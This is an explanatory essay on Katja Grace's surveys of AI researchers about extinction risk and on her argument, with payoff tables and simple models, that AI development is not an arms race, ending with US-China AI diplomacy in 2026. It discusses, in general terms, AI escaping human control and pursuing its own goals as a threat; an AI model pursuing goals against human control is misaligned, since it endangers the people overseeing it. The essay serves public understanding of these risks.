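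Sundin was right that the popular version was wrong, but the 4% is misleading too. It comes from dividing about 160 answers by all 4,271 invitations, although AI Impacts showed each extinction question to only a random subset of respondents. The 48% comes from the broader question, which 13% of the invited researchers answered. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, objected that a claim about researchers in general was misleading when only 17% had responded. Another forum user asked people to be kind to the survey's details, because it might be the most legible short argument they had for paying attention to AI risk.

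### The survey of October 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey that autumn on a much larger scale, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes. The team collected names from six publication venues instead of two and reached 18,459 working email addresses. The survey ran from 11 to 24 October and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The results were published in January 2024, and a journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which covers both surveys, followed in October 2025.

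Every respondent got the question about long-run effects and one of three questions about extinction or similar disempowerment. The 2023 answers were:

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
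| The same, because people can't control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The figure Grace had quoted in TIME fell from 48% to 38%. The wider range of venues doesn't seem to explain the drop, because respondents from NeurIPS and ICML held very similar opinions to the rest. But the means for the two extinction questions asked in both years barely changed, so there was no general swing towards optimism. Extinction from loss of control was again rated more likely than extinction from any cause, which is impossible. The samples were several times larger than in 2022, so chance is a less likely explanation this time.

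Grace and colleagues asked respondents what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Slower progress fell well short of a majority even though the assumption removed the worry that careful companies would lose their lead. Many researchers evidently saw a serious risk without concluding that a slowdown would help. Far more respondents, 70%, wanted society to give safety research more priority.

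The press mostly reported a single number. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* described the danger as AI becoming uncontrollable, although the median answer to the question about losing control of AI was 10%. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) called 5% the "average" estimate, but it is a median, and the means were about three times as high. Grace told IT Brew that even 5% was bad news.

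### Who answered, and what their answers are worth

Since 85% of the invited researchers did not respond, people already alarmed about AI might have supplied most of the answers. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by offering $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. Money attracts people who have no strong feelings about the subject, and in a pilot, researchers offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate than those who were not. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In *FAQ*, a 2025 post about the surveys' methods, Grace adds that larger surveys usually get lower response rates, and that about 10% is typical for one with more than 20,000 invitations.

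The team also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 people who had not responded. People in industry responded at 61% of the overall rate, women at 66%, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations at 69%. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had suspected that junior people were more likely to respond, and the citation figure supports this. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on answers about extremely bad outcomes. People in Asia also responded less often, and those who had studied there gave higher extinction estimates, so their lower response rate probably made the survey results slightly less pessimistic.

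The comparison covers careers and backgrounds but not opinions, and professors with the same number of citations can differ in how worried they are. Grace's best reply is that respondents who had thought little or very little about AI's social impacts also had a median of 5%. Such people are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise an alarm.

Some researchers do decline to take part because of their views. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them reflected an "AI-doomer" perspective. When Grace asked people who had not responded to a 2024 survey to explain why, only 12 did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

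In *FAQ*, Grace also denies that people quit when they reached the alarming questions, since 95% of respondents finished the 2023 survey. This defence is weaker for the figure quoted during the pause debate, which came from the 2022 survey, because only 73% finished that one. But even if everyone who began the 2022 survey and skipped the question would have answered below 10%, the share answering 10% or more would still have been about 36%.

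Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations connected with effective altruism, including Open Philanthropy, that have supported campaigns on existential risk. Grace replies that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little incentive to please anyone, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it.

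The answers' sensitivity to wording is harder to dismiss. In 2023 the combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the dates should be close. The form of the question mattered as well. Respondents who named the year in which the chance would reach 50% put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who estimated the chance for given years put it 34 years away. AI Impacts averages over such versions and reports the differences, but this doesn't establish which version is right.

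In a more extreme case, from a different study by Karger and colleagues (2023), college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk from AI nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that her respondents' 5% stands for a number that small. She argues that someone who means 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1. People who had thought more about the subject also gave somewhat higher estimates. She is less sure what respondents were imagining, since some wrote about outcomes other than extinction, and she concedes that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary.

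Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully. Grace largely agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, but says policymakers have to guess about the future anyway, and that the answers disprove the common belief that nobody working in AI worries about extinction. The surveys are good evidence against that belief, but much weaker evidence that the risk really is 5%. In Karger and colleagues' study, superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI experts.

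### Forecasts since 2023

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, after moving by one year in the previous six. Respondents in 2023 gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Even descriptions of what AI could already do in mathematics soon went out of date. Grace and colleagues note that an April 2024 report described AI as trailing people in competition mathematics. Three months later, DeepMind's AlphaProof won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

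Later surveys have used different questions. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of the researchers surveyed were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, while 11% named malicious use. The article presents this as a corrective to media hype, but the result is compatible with Grace's, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. In Grace's 2023 survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

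The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and successful forecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May of that year, when both experts and superforecasters expected more impact from AI than they had nine months earlier. The median expert estimated that AI would beat very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming that it happens this century. Neither date is earlier than when Grace's respondents had expected machines to surpass people at every task.

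This panel has had trouble with wording too. Its members predicted what share of the panel would later say that AI had progressed rapidly, and the institute first reported their answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. The discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post that announced the panel, records the correction. Grace ran a fourth survey of her own in 2024, and in October 2025 she still described its results as "coming soon".

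## Why Grace said AI is not an arms race

Grace's 2023 survey question about the pace of AI progress assumed that all projects would speed up or slow down together. In practice, one company or country can slow down alone, and a more reckless one may then overtake it. Many people who worry about AI conclude that the more careful ones have to hurry. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, warned Congress that regulation would slow American companies and benefit China.

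Grace thinks this argument assumes that AI is an arms race, which is far from obvious. In an arms race, strictly defined, going faster is each side's best selfish move whatever the other side does. She doubts that hurrying is good for companies and governments, though she doesn't deny that they are doing it.

### Three games

In her December 2022 essay, Grace modeled the arms race as a game in which two players each decide whether to build weapons. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who ends the round with more weapons takes everything the other owns, which is worth ten. If both build, they each lose a unit for nothing. But building is still the better choice for each player. If the rival builds, building means losing one instead of ten, and if the rival doesn't, it means gaining nine instead of nothing.

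Grace then changed the rules. In what she calls the suicide race, everything is destroyed if anyone builds, so both players lose ten and a builder has also wasted the cost of building. In a milder version, building destroys everything only half the time, and otherwise the players are back in the ordinary arms race. Your own average payoffs are:

| What happens | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of destruction |
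|---|---|---|---|
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| Only you build | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only your rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Nobody builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the suicide race, a player should never build, even if their rival does. If the chance of destruction is 50%, each player should copy the other, so neither has a reason to change course alone, whether both are building or neither is.

Grace chose 50% only as an example. If the chance of destruction is p and her other numbers stay the same, building alone yields 9 − 20p on average, which is negative once p is above 45%. If your rival is building, joining in yields −1 − 10p, which is better than the −10 from staying out until p reaches 90%. So below 45% the game is an ordinary arms race. The typical respondent in Grace's surveys put the risk from AI at 5% or 10%, well below that threshold.

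However, these payoffs treat extinction as no worse than losing to a rival, and Grace acknowledges that she made the numbers up. If each player loses 100 instead of ten from destruction, building alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%. The 90% threshold stays the same because a second builder adds no danger in this game, so a player whose rival is going to build anyway may as well build too. The games therefore give much more support to an agreement in which both sides hold back than to one side holding back alone. Grace likewise writes that doing nothing in the hope that a determined rival will follow doesn't necessarily make sense, but that it looks like a good strategy in theory if the two sides are also talking.

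### When one side's caution protects the other

Grace's friends had a better argument for racing than the simple games allow. They said that if there is even a small chance of surviving, and your side would use its victory a bit better, it is worth racing an opponent who is going to build AI anyway. Grace asked whether you wouldn't do more good by working on safety, since that would help whoever won. They replied that it would help only somewhat, because the other side might not use your research and probably has worse values. She doubted that foreign values were much worse, since any humans with such intelligence at their disposal would have a similar chance of creating something wonderful. Her friends answered that a foolish winner might use the technology to make a poorly considered version of its values permanent. Grace decided she would need paper to work through the argument.

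In the resulting spreadsheet, each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities, meaning work that makes AI more powerful. The more effort a player puts into capabilities relative to its opponent, the more likely it is to build AGI first. A player's total safety is its own safety work plus a fraction of the other's. The outcome depends on who wins, whether the AGI is aligned and how wisely the winner behaves. In a second version, the players choose how fast to go and the amount of alignment work is fixed.

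Grace filled in numbers that she expected to sound like a case for racing. In her scenario, an unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a 7% chance of leading to a mediocre lock-in. Your opponent is putting everything into capabilities. It has a 5% chance of making a mediocre lock-in actively terrible and a 5% chance of spoiling the future even with an aligned AGI, while you would make neither mistake. If you put everything into safety, your chance of winning falls from 50% to zero, and your opponent gets only half the benefit of your work. Putting everything into safety is still your best choice in the spreadsheet, because getting the opponent halfway to full safety is worth more than the chance of winning that you give up.

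The opponent in this example isn't very frightening, though. If nobody solves alignment, its victory is worse than yours only when a mediocre lock-in turns terrible, which happens in 5% of 7% of cases, or about one in 290. People who want to race usually expect a rival's victory to be much worse than this example assumes.

A smaller illustration, also with invented numbers, makes it easier to vary how bad losing would be. Suppose that winning safely is worth 1 to you, a rival's safe win is worth v, and a catastrophe is worth 0. If both sides race, each wins half the time, and the result is safe half the time whoever wins. Racing then yields

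0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × v) = 0.25 + 0.25v

If you slow down and do safety work, your rival always wins, but the result is safe 70% of the time, so slowing yields 0.7v. Slowing is the better choice if v is above 0.25 / 0.45, which means a rival's safe victory is at least about 56% as good as your own. Without any risk of catastrophe, racing yields 0.5 + 0.5v and slowing yields v, so racing is better whenever v is below 1, as in an ordinary arms race.

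The result depends above all on your safety work protecting your rival's system. If the rival ignores the work and its system is still safe only half the time, slowing yields 0.5v, which is better than racing only if you would prefer the rival to win. The result also depends on the risk being large. If racing has a 5% chance of catastrophe and your work cuts it to 3%, the same proportional reduction as before, slowing is better only if v is above 0.96. The illustration also has just two players, and your restraint would achieve less if there were a third who was racing and uninterested in safety.

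### Thin ice

TIME published Grace's article *AI Is Not an Arms Race* on 31 May 2023, the day after the statement on extinction. In it she made the argument without the game theory. A party to a classic arms race could always in theory get ahead and win, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case a party can lose by rushing.

She lists several things that change the game: how much safety people gain by going slower, how much one party's safety work reduces the risk for everyone, and whether coming second is a small loss or a major disaster. In the illustration above, the first two determine the rise from 50% to 70%, and the third is v. The illustration leaves out two others she lists, how much the danger grows when more parties speed up and how others respond, and either could change the answer.

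The article also separates the interests of AI developers from everyone else's. Grace writes that for most people it may not matter much whether Meta beats Microsoft, but that researchers and investors who want fame and fortune might care a lot. For a member of the public whose v is 1, racing yields 0.5 and slowing yields 0.7. For an investor in one of the companies whose v is 0.2, racing yields 0.3 and slowing only 0.14, so the investor could be right to want a race that makes everybody else worse off. Grace argues that talk of an arms race strengthens the idea that developers have to pursue their own interests, and she says the rest of us should be wary of letting them decide. But Meta and Microsoft are her easiest case, because many Americans who don't care which company wins do care whether the winner is American or Chinese.

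She prefers to compare AI to a crowd standing on thin ice, with great riches on the far shore. They could all get there by stepping carefully. But one person, knowing that sprinting might break the ice and drown everyone, reasons that Bob might go for it and "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob". In this comparison, unlike in the simple games, each extra runner puts more strain on the ice. It also assumes that there are enough riches for everyone who crosses, so it leaves out one reason to run, which is the fear that the first person across will take everything and rule the others.

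Even if AI were an arms race, Grace writes, the best move would be to get out of it where possible. People can talk to each other, make commitments and check that others keep them, and lobby governments for regulation and agreements. In the December 2022 essay, Grace had pointed out that if only fear of China kept the United States from passing laws against AI risk, then China was in an excellent position to reduce the risk, since it could propose that both slow down and the United States would agree. She also thought Americans treated Asia as too remote to influence. She had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers there, and perhaps a hundred had replied. She found dealing with them a lot like dealing with people in the United States. This is some evidence that scientists can talk across borders, though it doesn't show that governments would give up a weapon.

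### Slowing down alone

In her 2023 interview with Hear This Idea, Grace raised what she called "a wild proposal": America could slow down a lot by itself, without worrying about the race with China. She thought this would be a costly signal, an act that is convincing because people who didn't mean it wouldn't do it. China would see that America was clearly not trying to win, and might start to worry about the risk too. In ordinary diplomacy, each side promises not to rush ahead, but both still talk as though rushing ahead would be in their interest. A country that stopped by itself would be denying that rushing ahead was in its interest.

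One of the hosts wondered what would have happened if the United States had openly refused to build nuclear weapons. Grace thought the cases differed because everyone knew what a nuclear weapon would do. If a rival had clearly declined to build one, you might have concluded there was something you didn't understand. But people disagree about how dangerous AI is, so a country that holds back gives others some evidence of how dangerous it believes AI to be.

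The signal could make slowing worthwhile even for someone who is quite averse to losing. In the earlier illustration with v at 0.4, racing yields 0.35 and slowing alone yields 0.28. If the rival slows down too, and each side still has an even chance of winning and the result is safe 90% of the time, the outcome is worth 0.63. Slowing first is then the better bet if it has more than a 20% chance of persuading the rival to follow.

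It might not have such a chance. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that nobody can yet monitor a temporary pause, and that one country's announcement that it has stopped isn't credible without assurances. A rival might suspect that the training had only moved somewhere secret. Most of the debate about a pause has also been about a different proposal. In Scott Alexander's 2026 dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps asking for a transparent agreement that both America and China can enforce, and keeps having to explain that a unilateral pause wouldn't work.

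### The case for racing

Grace's game is a suicide race only for players who believe in the danger. A rival who thinks the chance of destruction is zero sees an ordinary arms race and will build regardless of what you do. Even if you are sure the chance is 50%, building too is then your better option by Grace's own numbers, because you lose six instead of ten. One reader of her essay pointed out that many people close to the US government consider it plainly good to be ahead of China in every technology, and would regard existential risk from AI as a speculative theory that it would be terrible to act on. Another LessWrong reader had the impression that China mostly doesn't believe in existential risk and mainly wants to be free of American export controls.

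Safety work may not reach the people who need it, either. A rival may distrust the work or find that using it slows down its systems. Safety work could even backfire. Grace conceded in the Hear This Idea interview that a country that knew how to align a powerful system might build one and take over, while one that didn't might be too scared to try. In that case, publishing a solution to alignment would remove a rival's best reason to wait.

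How bad it would be to lose also matters. If a dictatorship used AI to make its rule permanent, some people would consider that about as bad as extinction. For them v is zero, so slowing down gains nothing, however much safety work spreads. An agreement doesn't reassure them much, because the other side might cheat. Suppose America is ahead, both countries stop, and China secretly resumes after a few years. Even if inspectors find out quickly, America may have lost most of its lead before it restarts.

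Grace has a good answer to one part of this. A careful team's victory is worth little if the team has no way to make its system safe. If the worry is that AI will pursue its own goals, the good intentions of the people who launch it don't help. She also mentions nuclear non-proliferation as an example of countries coordinating on something difficult. But on the models above, AI is an arms race for someone who thinks that the risk is small, that careful people can reduce it further and that losing would be a disaster, and she has no reply to that person.

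Many safety measures slow AI development so little that this dispute hardly affects the case for them. Alexander argued on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) that the effect of AI safety on the race with China is too small to matter. By his figures, as summarised in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, and safety rules would add at most 1% or 2% to the cost of training. That is a strong argument for safety rules. A pause of several years would give up much more of the lead, so whether AI is an arms race still matters when considering a pause.

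### Wooden horses

Grace posted *AI as a Trojan horse race* on 2 April 2026, after finding that her point was hard to get across. People see companies going fast and saying they are racing, and ask how this could fail to be a race. Grace compares it to chess champions playing aggressive chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. However much chess they play, it isn't a chess tournament, and anyone there who wants to win something is making a mistake.

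The distinction matters because people use the race to justify moving fast even if it badly harms others, and to justify giving up on coordination on the grounds that competitors have too much to gain from winning to ever stop. Both justifications require that going fast is in the competitors' interest, and the fact that they are going fast doesn't establish that it is.

Grace asks readers to imagine several cities, each trying to drag a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies get one. The horses may hold treasure or enemy soldiers. She asks whether it is enough to know that other cities are pulling theirs in, and whether you would then be satisfied with having the biggest horse in your town square.

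The Trojan horse analogy works well for a city deciding about its own horse, but it is less accurate about the city's rivals. If a city's enemies pull in a horse full of soldiers, the city loses nothing and may be glad, whereas an AI that escapes human control in China endangers Americans too. A country that suspects AI is dangerous therefore has a reason, which ancient cities lacked, to warn its rivals.

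People do sometimes race by mistake. Harvard International Review describes the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American policymakers feared that the Soviet Union had more nuclear-capable missiles and built more of their own to catch up. By the early 1960s it was clear that the United States had been ahead. Those policymakers were wrong about who was winning, whereas the mistake Grace suspects with AI is about whether winning is desirable. AI developers' behaviour is also some evidence about their incentives, since they know more than most people about what they are building. But if their private rewards are large enough, they may build it knowing the risk.

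One reader replied to Grace that people confuse an arms race with a competition won by crossing a finish line first. The reader thought "race" might be the correct word if AI could rapidly improve itself, but that it would then be more important to note how terrifying the situation was. Another comment expressed confusion that people who seem to believe in such a finish line are so relaxed about it.

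By late 2026 the American and Chinese governments were talking about the danger and still competing. They had held no official AI talks since 2024, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). By September Altman, who had once warned Congress about China, was urging the two presidents to make a deal, which he thought would fit on one page. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that month and agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

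The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week the US government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

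Bessent's argument about cyberattacks describes a situation closer to a real arms race than anything in Grace's post. An AI that breaks into American networks on its owner's orders is working as intended, so in Grace's analogy it is a horse full of treasure. Her argument applies to systems that nobody controls. A government can face both dangers at once, and moving faster may help with the first but make the second worse.

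There is slightly more evidence now than in 2023 that influential people in China take the second danger seriously. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes an article that *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published four days before Trump announced that he and Xi would work on "joint guardrails" for AI. The article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. But it may represent only the journal's view, and it didn't call for slowing down. Meanwhile, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Publishing a warning requires almost no sacrifice compared with halting a training run, and neither government has yet sent the other a signal that requires as much sacrifice as the one Grace proposed.
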